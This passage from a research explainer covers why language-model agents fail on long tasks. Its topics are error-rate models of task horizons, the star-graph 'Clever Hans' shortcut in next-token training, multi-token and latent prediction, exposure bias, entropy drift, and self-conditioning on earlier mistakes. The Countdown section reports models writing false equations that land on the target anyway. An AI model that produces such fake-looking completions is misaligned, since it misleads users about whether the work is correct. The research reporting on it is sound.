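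The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian is also hard to reconcile with a constant risk per minute. If an agent succeeds on 95% of two-minute tasks, a constant risk would lower its success rate to 46% on 30-minute tasks, which are fifteen times as long. Nguyen and Fithian found almost no change in difficulty over that range. One possible reason is that the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent, as with the document tasks that Khanal and colleagues used.

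The risk of failure per step could still be constant within each task but differ between tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 1% chance of failure per step and the other half have 0.1%. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 180 steps and its 80% horizon about 44. The 80% horizon is 24% of the 50% horizon, compared with 32% if every task had the same constant risk. Success also falls more slowly on very long tasks than it would if all tasks were equally risky, because the agent still completes many of the less risky ones.

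The competing curves differ most on very long tasks. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, Ord's formula gives a success rate of 0.1%, while METR's curve gives about 9% if β is 0.7. Very long tasks also have the fewest measured human times, so the existing data can't show which curve is more accurate.

### Performance on paid work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, but much paid work has neither. METR found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

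The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often judges consider the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. At the time, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

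This is further evidence of fast progress, on work that METR's tasks hardly cover. But the index doesn't measure a horizon, because an agent can fail either because it lost track of a long project or because it finished and the design was ugly. Anthropic gives GPT-6 Astra, the model with a horizon of about a working week, a score of only about 21%, so an agent that can finish a week's worth of well-specified software work may still fail most freelance projects.

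In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is much wider than most people think. It compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available at the start of September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes.

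The comparison is rough. Naam estimated these horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than taking them from METR's measurements. He also discusses the objection that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of the requests were impossible or too vague to satisfy, no agent could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. Even so, a difference of more than thirtyfold is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of job that someone can safely hand over at work.

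### Is there a fixed limit?

The increase from GPT-4's four minutes to a working week is about 600-fold, or a little over nine doublings. Models still write one token at a time, so autoregressive generation can't have set a fixed limit at any of the task lengths they have since passed. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, so the growth is unlikely to be due only to METR's choice of tasks.

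LeCun's formula is consistent with this growth if the rate of lasting errors has kept falling. His conclusion that the problem couldn't be fixed without a redesign fits the evidence less well, because developers have made large improvements through training and through software that lets models check their work. Chen and colleagues note that the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness, so some of the limit came from outside the model.

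Small errors explain part of the limit. They explain why success falls as tasks get longer, and why a model that usually finishes a day's work may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. But GPT-5's results suggest that a large part of the limit comes from specific tasks that the model can't do, however often it tries. Making fewer random errors would help little on those tasks.

Task horizons may not keep growing at this rate, and Chen and colleagues treat the trend as a measurement, not a law. As long as some errors go unrepaired, a model will fail more often than it succeeds on long enough tasks.

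## Does next-token training favour the next words over the whole task?

GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which random slips can't explain. One possible cause is next-token prediction. It scores a model on each token separately, so the model might learn to continue a text smoothly without learning to choose steps that lead to the goal.

The training loss formula doesn't favour nearby words, but on some tasks a model trained with it can learn every easy step without learning the one decision the task depends on.

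### What the loss measures

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each calculated from the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, its chance of writing the whole answer is the product of the three, 0.36. The same rule holds for an answer *y* of any length *n* to a prompt *x*:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

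Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The training loss for a correct answer y* is therefore also the loss for the answer as a whole:

L = −Σₜ log P(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁) = −log P(y* | x)

In the example, the losses on the three tokens are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). They add up to 1.02, which is −ln 0.36.

Lowering the total loss on an answer makes the complete answer more likely. Over all the training text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data at every position. A model that achieved this would write each complete solution as often as it occurs in the data. If 90% of the training solutions to some kind of problem were correct, 90% of the model's would be too.

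*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls this argument perhaps the most tempting defence of the method, because it applies to every kind of text, including text that took careful planning. But the argument only describes a perfect predictor, and training may not produce one.

### One decision in a thousand tokens

Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and depends on one decision with five options, such as which of five functions contains a bug. A model predicts the other 999 tokens perfectly but can only guess at the decision, so it gives the right option a probability of 0.2. Its loss on that token is:

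−ln 0.2 = ln 5 = 1.61 nats

The model's loss averages only 0.0016 nats per token over the solution, as if it had given every token a probability of 99.84%, yet four out of five of its solutions are wrong.

Suppose a second model always makes the right decision but gives each of the other tokens a probability of 0.99. Its loss is about 0.01 nats on each of those tokens, or 10 nats in total. With greedy decoding, it would write the correct solution every time, but its loss is six times that of the model that guesses.

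The guess would be even harder to notice in ordinary text, much of which no model can predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of about 2.35 nats per token on educational web pages for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. An extra 0.0016 nats would raise that loss by less than a tenth of one percent.

Training still acts on the decision even when the average loss is small. Each training example raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability. That is 0.8 for the decision and zero for tokens the model already predicts perfectly, so in this simple case only the decision is left to learn. The model may still fail to learn it if this one token doesn't contain enough information about how to decide.

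### The star-graph task

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task where this happens. A star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms, each of which is a chain of nodes. The model gets a list of the connections in random order, then the start node and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write the path between them. Here is a made-up example with three arms:

- Connections: 61→88, 12→40, 94→16, 12→5, 7→33, 29→94, 12→29, 5→61, 40→7
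- Start: 12
- Goal: 88
- Answer: 12, 5, 61, 88

The task is easy if you work backwards. The only connection to 88 comes from 61, and the only connection to 61 comes from 5, which is connected to the start.

With teacher forcing, the model can predict most of the answer without doing this. When it learns to predict 61, its input already contains the true path so far, 12 and 5. Only one connection leaves 5, so the model can follow it to 61. It can find 88 the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

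The cheat doesn't work for the first step, because three connections leave node 12. To predict 5, the model has to trace the path back from 88. The later tokens spell out that path, so they could have helped the model learn to trace it. But once the model can predict them by looking up one connection at a time, their loss is almost zero and they provide almost no training signal, so the model has to learn the tracing from the first step alone.

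This is difficult because a partly correct method does no better than guessing. If the model could use any of ten operations at each of four stages, only one of the 10,000 combinations would trace the path correctly. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path, although their argument depends on assumptions about how models learn.

They trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape with different numbers. The table gives the share of paths that GPT-2 Large, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model, got completely right.

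| Arms | Nodes in each path | Random guess | Standard training | Path written backwards | True path hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. A small transformer (the architecture behind GPT-2 and most other language models) and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in the same way.

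When the model learned to write the path backwards, from goal to start, every step became a simple lookup and it made almost no mistakes. For the last column, the researchers replaced the true path in the model's input with dummy tokens, so it had to work out every node from the graph. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large learned the first step on three of the five graph sizes. But this kind of training is hard, and the small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graph and Mamba on none.

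To test their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the normally trained models a random first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, GPT-2 Large then followed that arm to its end at least 99.7% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Every step in these answers followed a real connection in the graph, so someone checking one step at a time would find no errors.

The small transformer made its decisive mistake at the first step. When the researchers supplied the correct first step, it almost always completed the path, even when the path was 40 nodes long. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors therefore doesn't explain this failure.

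Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens when models learn to write stories. An author may decide early that a traitor is secretly a double agent, but reveal it only near the end. By the time the model predicts the ending, it has already read about the betrayal and the secret, so it can predict the ending without learning how the author prepared for it. They expect such a model to invent arbitrary twists and then force an ending to fit them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

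*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports a different way predictable steps can be a poor guide. Models were trained to find the shortest route through a graph by writing out their working. All the training examples reached the best route, but some used more steps in their working than necessary. The models trained on the longer examples were more confident about each next token than those trained on the efficient ones.

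### How much depends on the form of the task

Later experiments show that next-token training can teach the star-graph task under other conditions. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure with small models, then changed how the graph was written while keeping teacher forcing. Each version had 11 training runs.

When Frydenlund shuffled the arms but kept each arm's connections together and in order, the models learned two-arm graphs in every run, but learned five-arm graphs in only one. When the start and goal also came before the graph, every run succeeded with up to five arms. These models read from left to right, so a goal that comes after the graph can't influence how they process it. But with fully shuffled connections, putting the goal first didn't help at all.

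So teacher forcing isn't enough to cause the failure. But the ordered version is much easier, because the prompt lists each path from start to finish.

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) found in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* that autoregressive models can learn the task even with shuffled connections if they get enough data. The researchers generated new graphs throughout training, up to 50 million per run, and the number the models needed rose steeply with graph size. The models learned much faster when the loss included the tokens describing the graph as well as those in the path.

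The same study tested diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. These models filled in the path from the goal backwards and needed far fewer training examples. This advantage disappeared when the models had to predict only the first step.

A model that writes out its reasoning can also work backwards before answering. Trainin and colleagues found that writing out reasoning improved the scores of full-sized autoregressive models on established planning benchmarks, although models need training to do this well. Reasoning models get this training, so the star-graph results probably overstate the problem for them.

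Nagarajan also helped find a version of the task that next-token training solves. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise a single graph of up to 50,000 nodes, one connection at a time. During the same training, they trained the models to find paths on 75% of the graph's arms. Given a goal on one of the remaining arms, the models predicted the correct first step with up to 100% accuracy, even when the path-finding training covered only first steps.

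The researchers found that the models represented nodes on the same arm in similar ways. A model could therefore choose its first node by picking the one most similar to the goal, without tracing the path between them. This is closer to reasoning about familiar facts than to solving a new problem. An agent usually sees the relevant files or orders for the first time in its context, so its situation is more like the original task.

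### Do models plan ahead anyway?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, it was already representing words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers altered this representation, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

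Next-token training can encourage this kind of planning. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model can predict "an" more confidently if it already represents the noun internally. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used such sentences to test Qwen-3, a family of open-weight models. They counted it as planning only if an internal representation of the later word caused the model to write that word and shaped the words before it.

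The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the model's features that represented the coming noun made it worse at choosing "an". Amplifying these features greatly improved models' performance on cases they had got wrong.

The larger Qwen models also completed more than half of the rhyming couplets successfully. They often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

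*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found even less planning in three model families. Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' internal activity at the end of the first line, more clearly in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information when it wrote the rhyme. The others relied instead on the word they had to rhyme with. A model can therefore contain information about a later word without using it to plan.

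On the other hand, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using rhyming and question-answering tasks. These studies used different tests, so it is unclear how common planning is in models of this size. Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after next-token prediction, so its rhymes don't show which part of its training led to the planning.

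The rhymes show that a language model can take account of more than its next word. But the plan for a rhyme only has to last for one line, while a plan for rewriting eight files might have to last for thousands of tokens.

### Training on more than the next token

If the next token is too narrow a target, an obvious change is to make the model predict further ahead. In multi-token prediction, the model has several output layers and predicts the next *k* tokens at once. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is:

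L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log Pₘ(yₜ₊ₘ | y₁, …, yₜ)

*m* runs from 1 to *k*, and Pₘ is the prediction for the token *m* places ahead. If *k* is 1, this is ordinary next-token training, averaged over the text. In the example with start node 12, a model with *k* = 2 has to predict 61 before seeing 5, so it can't use the Clever Hans cheat for that prediction. After training, the model can still write one token at a time, using only the first output layer.

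In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that predicting one extra token was enough to solve a two-arm star graph. They also tested the method on a binary tree, where the path forks at every node and the cheat never works. There, next-token training began to succeed with more data, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so avoiding the cheat can't be its only advantage. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified two-layer model, training with *k* = 2 leads the model to look at the goal first and then find the node before it.

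Teoh and colleagues' method, next-latent prediction, adds a training target based on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the next token's probabilities. During training, a small extra network predicts the next hidden state from the current one and the next token. This pushes the model to keep a summary of everything that matters for the rest of the text. Developers can drop the extra network after training.

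Latent lookahead changes both how a model learns and how it writes. In Noci, Bachmann and colleagues' *Thinking into the Future* (2026), the model feeds its hidden states back into itself for several steps before producing a token. Training matches each step to one of the upcoming tokens. The model can then revise its first prediction in light of the later ones, as a Sudoku player might rule out a 3 in one square after realising that it must go in another.

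| Method | Task | Next-token training | New method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | Two-arm star graph | 50% | 100% | Huang and colleagues |
| Multi-token prediction | 3-SAT | 10.4% | 87.5% | Huang and colleagues |
| Multi-token prediction | Countdown | 60.3% | 64.9% | Huang and colleagues |
| Next-latent prediction | Countdown | 33.1% | 58.7% | Teoh and colleagues |
| Latent lookahead | 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 35.5% | Noci and colleagues |
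| Latent lookahead | 7×7 maze | 18.5% | 21.5% | Noci and colleagues |

In 3-SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. In Countdown, it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The two Countdown results come from different set-ups, so they don't show which method is better. When Teoh and colleagues tested both methods under the same conditions, multi-token prediction reached 57.3%, almost as high as their own method, next-latent prediction. The difference was larger on star graphs, where only next-latent prediction came close to 100% on all three sizes they tried.

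*Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports a smaller gain on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. With the most training data, its best version of multi-token prediction scored 85.7%, compared with 77.9% for next-token training.

The wrong answers in Countdown look like small false completions. Each solution in Teoh and colleagues' test had three equations, and most of the wrong arithmetic was in the last one. The first two equations had often left the model with numbers that couldn't produce the target. It then wrote a false equation that ended in the target anyway, like writing 7 × 4 = 24 when the target is 24.

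Teoh and colleagues also trained models on routes through Manhattan. After standard training, the model's top choice for the next turn was always legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its choices, they found connections that don't exist, which checking single turns had not revealed. When they forced the model to take random detours on trips it hadn't seen before, it produced a valid route 85% of the time. Models trained with next-latent or multi-token prediction did so 95% of the time.

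### Does it help larger models?

The gains in the table come mostly from small models trained on a single kind of puzzle. Huang and colleagues' star-graph model had 16 million parameters, and Noci and colleagues' Sudoku model had only two layers. But a much deeper model with standard training still did worse on 4×4 Sudokus. It had 32 layers and scored 80%, while the two-layer model with latent lookahead scored 93.5%.

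The gains largely disappear on ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested them on a set of standard language tasks. Next-token training averaged 58.8%, next-latent prediction 59.2% at best, and multi-token prediction 58.7%. Both new methods also made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token.

*KORMo* (2025) compared the objectives on a small model with 60 billion tokens of English and found next-token training more stable and efficient. Noci and colleagues tried to add latent lookahead to two existing models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Results on mathematics and logic were mixed, and about the same overall as with standard training. The models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead after being trained without it.

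These tests may have missed some benefits, because many standard language questions need little planning. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that multi-token prediction improves results in mathematics and programming, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V3. But none of these studies tested whether changing the training objective helps an agent finish a job that takes hours.

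Outcome-based reinforcement learning also changes the objective, by scoring the whole attempt. In the 1,000-token example, the model that guesses would succeed in one attempt out of five. Every successful attempt would contain the right decision, so the reward would directly favour that decision.

Feedback on finished answers gives a model less to learn from when success is very rare. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that it can teach a plan to a model that almost never produces one. A model that guessed at ten decisions in a row, each with five options and one right choice, would succeed about once in ten million attempts. It would learn much faster if it could already make most of the decisions correctly, or if it got credit for partial progress.

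## Does a model drift because it reads its own output?

Teacher forcing also creates a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call *exposure bias*. A model trains on existing text but has to continue from its own when it writes. The training text contains plenty of human mistakes, but not the ones this model makes, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own. If exposure bias is serious, one bad step makes the next more likely to be bad, and a long task gets harder as it goes on.

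### Learning to drive from good drivers

Robotics researchers know the problem from *imitation learning*, which trains a program to copy an expert. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, they record the expert and train the program to predict what the expert did in each situation. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

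Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. The recordings contain almost no examples of steering back from the verge. When the program drifts slightly to one side, the view is unlike anything in its training, so it steers worse and drifts further.

The cost rises quickly with distance. Suppose the program makes a mistake on one step in 10,000 and can never get back onto the road. On a drive of 100 steps, it spends half a step off the road on average. On a drive of 1,000 steps, it spends 48. The drive is ten times as long but costs almost a hundred times as much, because there are more chances to leave the road and more steps to lose afterwards. For an error rate *e* and a drive of *H* steps, the average loss is at most about:

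eH² / 2

If the program could always recover within five steps, the average loss would be at most 5eH, which is half a step on the longer drive.

DAgger, a method from 2011, teaches this kind of recovery. The program drives, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the program gets into. As Foster, Block and Misra explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the loss then grows in proportion to the length of the drive rather than to the square of that length, as long as mistakes are easy to undo.

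Language-model agents also drift away from the experts they learn from. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) studies two coding agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on transcripts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It converts the text of each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, then measures how far the agents' turns are from Claude's. The distance grew as the runs went on, while random samples of Claude's own runs stayed close to one another throughout. This is evidence of drift, but it doesn't show how much harm the drift does, because an agent can differ from Claude without doing worse.

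### Does the loss have to grow with length?

The formula eH²/2 is a worst case. It uses only the error rate on single steps, and Foster and colleagues showed that the standard training loss for language models can give a much better guarantee. That loss adds up to the loss on the whole answer, so a model with a low enough loss must produce whole texts much like those of its source:

D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ) / n

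*D* is a distance between the model's texts and the source's. *N* is the number of candidate models training can choose from, *n* is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If someone marks each text from 0 to 1, the model's average mark is at most *D* below the source's. With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and a δ of 1%, the limit on *D* is about 0.06. Text length doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for 100 tokens as for 100,000.

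The guarantee requires one of the candidates to match the source exactly. The number of candidates also must not grow with the length of the text, which is realistic for a language model because it uses the same parameters at every position. Finally, the score must be for the whole text, because a longer task has more points to lose if each step earns its own point.

Foster and colleagues also trained programs to imitate experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The programs did no worse relative to the experts when the episodes were longer. The researchers' small experiments with generated text showed mostly the same pattern, though less clearly.

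The condition least likely to hold for a language model is an exact match with the source. No model of limited size can represent everything people write, and a small model trained on a large one's transcripts may be unable to do what the large one did. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens then. Suppose the best available candidate is at a distance *d* from the source. In bad cases, next-token training picks a different candidate, whose squared distance (ignoring constant factors) is:

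d² × H

If *d* is 0.01 and the text has 1,000 tokens, the trained model's distance could be about 0.32. So even when a very good model is available, training may produce one that gets much worse as the text gets longer.

The training data contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method whose error stays within a constant factor of the best candidate's at any length, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. They also give a modified training loss that keeps this factor roughly proportional to *H*, while the ordinary loss can do worse. No method that adds up a separate loss for each token can improve on proportional growth.

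Better algorithms don't get far past the barrier either. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can remove nearly all of the growth for a simplified class of language models. When these models have a vocabulary of only two tokens, extra computation can divide the growth by any fixed number.

These results are about worst cases, so they don't show how much real models drift. Foster and colleagues' guarantee shows that errors don't have to build up when a model writes one token at a time, contrary to what LeCun thought. But the guarantee requires a perfect match, which real models don't have, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

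### Text that gets less predictable

One sign of drift is that a model becomes less certain about the next token as it writes. The entropy formula that Khanal and colleagues applied to tool calls can measure this uncertainty too. If a model had learned the language perfectly, it would be as uncertain about its own text as about human text:

average entropy on its own text = average loss on human text

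In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2 was much less certain about the next word when continuing its own text than when predicting human text. Its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing between 23.7 equally likely words on human text and 61.2 on its own. Its uncertainty on its own text started near the level for human text and rose as the text got longer. In three other models, the figure was between 23% and 66% higher on their own text than on human text.

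The same thing happens in newer, larger models than GPT-2. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested four families of base models, which are trained to predict the next token but not to follow instructions. The largest had 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Over that length, their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own text kept rising.

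Size made little difference for ordinary text. The excess entropy scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times as large had only 11% less. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so a model ten times as large had half as much. Newer model families did better on text, with an exponent of about −0.13, but a tenfold increase in size still reduced the excess by only about a quarter.

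Cao and colleagues offer an explanation based on rare words. Suppose a model writes a word that it saw only once in training. It has little to go on when it chooses the next word, so that choice is more random, and the text can go off course. More training data makes this word less rare but also brings in new rare words. In their simplified mathematical model, the *r*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α. After training on *m* items, the chance of producing one that appeared only once is proportional to:

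m^(1/α − 1)

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For the tested code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, close to the measured value. The match is encouraging but rests on only three collections of text.

Chatbot users rarely see text degrade like this, partly because of instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy, as does a temperature below 1. In the largest models, instruction tuning lowered entropy so much that they became overconfident about their own text. Both changes also raise the loss on human text, because the model gives less probability to some of what people write. The researchers proved that a procedure can in principle correct the entropy without raising the loss, but the procedure is impractical.

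Instruction tuning may therefore help explain why long output stays fluent when the task has stalled. A model with low entropy rarely picks the unlikely tokens that would make its prose incoherent. But entropy doesn't measure whether the text advances the task, so an agent that confidently proposes the same rounding fix ten times would have very low entropy. This is an inference from the results, since Cao and colleagues didn't measure whether models completed tasks.

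### A running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests directly whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. If the first word is "alarm", worth 88, and the second is "coach", worth −31, the right answers are 88 and then 57.

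The model doesn't have to plan or know anything, because each message specifies which word to use and the dictionary is in its context. It only has to carry out the plan, a step Sinha and colleagues call *execution*.

They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake.

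Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors don't explain the drop. For example, if the model answers 60 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 10, 70 is correct for that turn.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the made-up answers contain no errors, any decline since the first turn must be due to length. Since the context is equally long in every case, any further decline as the share of errors rises must be due to the errors.

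Even with a perfect history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Their accuracy fell further as Sinha and colleagues put more errors into the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

Larger models stayed much more accurate as tasks got longer. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in their history rose, so size alone didn't remove self-conditioning.

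Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its context. A series of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely, just as a series of right answers makes another right one more likely. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which may be why size doesn't help here. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents similarly imitated their own previous responses as if they were examples to follow. The models' attention, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one, was strongly focused on those responses.

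If old mistakes cause new ones, hiding them from the model should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this by showing Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns. The model kept going for longer, and a shorter window worked better than a longer one. But keeping a running total is unusually well suited to this method because the last total contains everything the model needs from the past, while an agent might need to know what it decided 200 turns ago.

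Asking models to recheck their earlier answers on every turn worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks took up so much context that the models ended up failing sooner.

### Does thinking first solve the problem?

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in thinking mode, which turns them into reasoning models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

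Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Or the models may benefit because the software deletes their thinking after each turn, so they start the next one afresh. When the researchers read the thinking, they found the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't have the same effect. Gemma3 models still did worse after a history of errors, though that experiment is harder to interpret because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for all the earlier turns.

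Reinforcement learning also deals with exposure bias more directly, because the model learns from its own attempts, mistakes included, much as the driving program does with DAgger. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried an alternative that takes less computation. They trained models to notice and fix artificial errors inserted into correct reasoning. This didn't improve performance much even on simple tasks, because the artificial errors differed from the ones the models made themselves. Even when a model noticed its own error, it often repeated it.

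Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without thinking first, even very large models managed no more than about six words.

| Model, with thinking | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

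All four models are from 2025, and today's best models are much stronger. GPT-5 presumably had to write out many intermediate steps and build on them to add up more than 2,000 numbers. So a model can rely on its own output for a long time without going wrong, if that output is good enough.

A model could in theory learn to add a list of numbers without going through it in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to shortcut. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without thinking, but they did much better with it.

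### Wrong drafts still mislead reasoning models

Later experiments suggest that thinking only partly solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, coding and puzzle problems. They showed each model one or two failed solutions, told it to check them, then asked for a new solution. The table gives the share of correct answers on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

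| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two strongest models lost only a few points, which could be chance with so few problems. The other two lost much more, and similar drops appeared on much larger sets of questions. On 653 arithmetic puzzles, Qwen3-32B fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft and to 25% with two.

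The wrong drafts influenced the structure of the models' solutions as well as their answers. In these puzzles, the player must combine four numbers to make 24, so the researchers could draw each solution as a tree and count how many changes would turn one tree into another. By this measure, the solutions the models wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer to it than the solutions they wrote on their own. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't prevent this, and accuracy still dropped on most of the tests.

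These results seem to contradict those of Sinha and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3-32B. The difference may come from what the models could see. In the running-total task, the history contained only wrong numbers, because the software had deleted the reasoning behind them. Cheng and colleagues showed the models entire wrong solutions, which offer more to imitate. Most of these drafts also came from other models, so this experiment tests the effect of reading errors in general, not just the model's own.

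In one test by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, read its own solution and tried again, repeating this several times. Its accuracy gradually fell. When it made separate attempts instead and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

Wrong answers earlier in a conversation have a similar effect. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) put mistakes into the conversations of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. The simulated user never pointed out the mistake. Performance dropped by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and by 40% on programming. In tests with smaller models, it dropped by at least another 14% when the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Each model had already failed the programming problems once, so the drop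 would probably be smaller on an average task.

### Failures outside the laboratory

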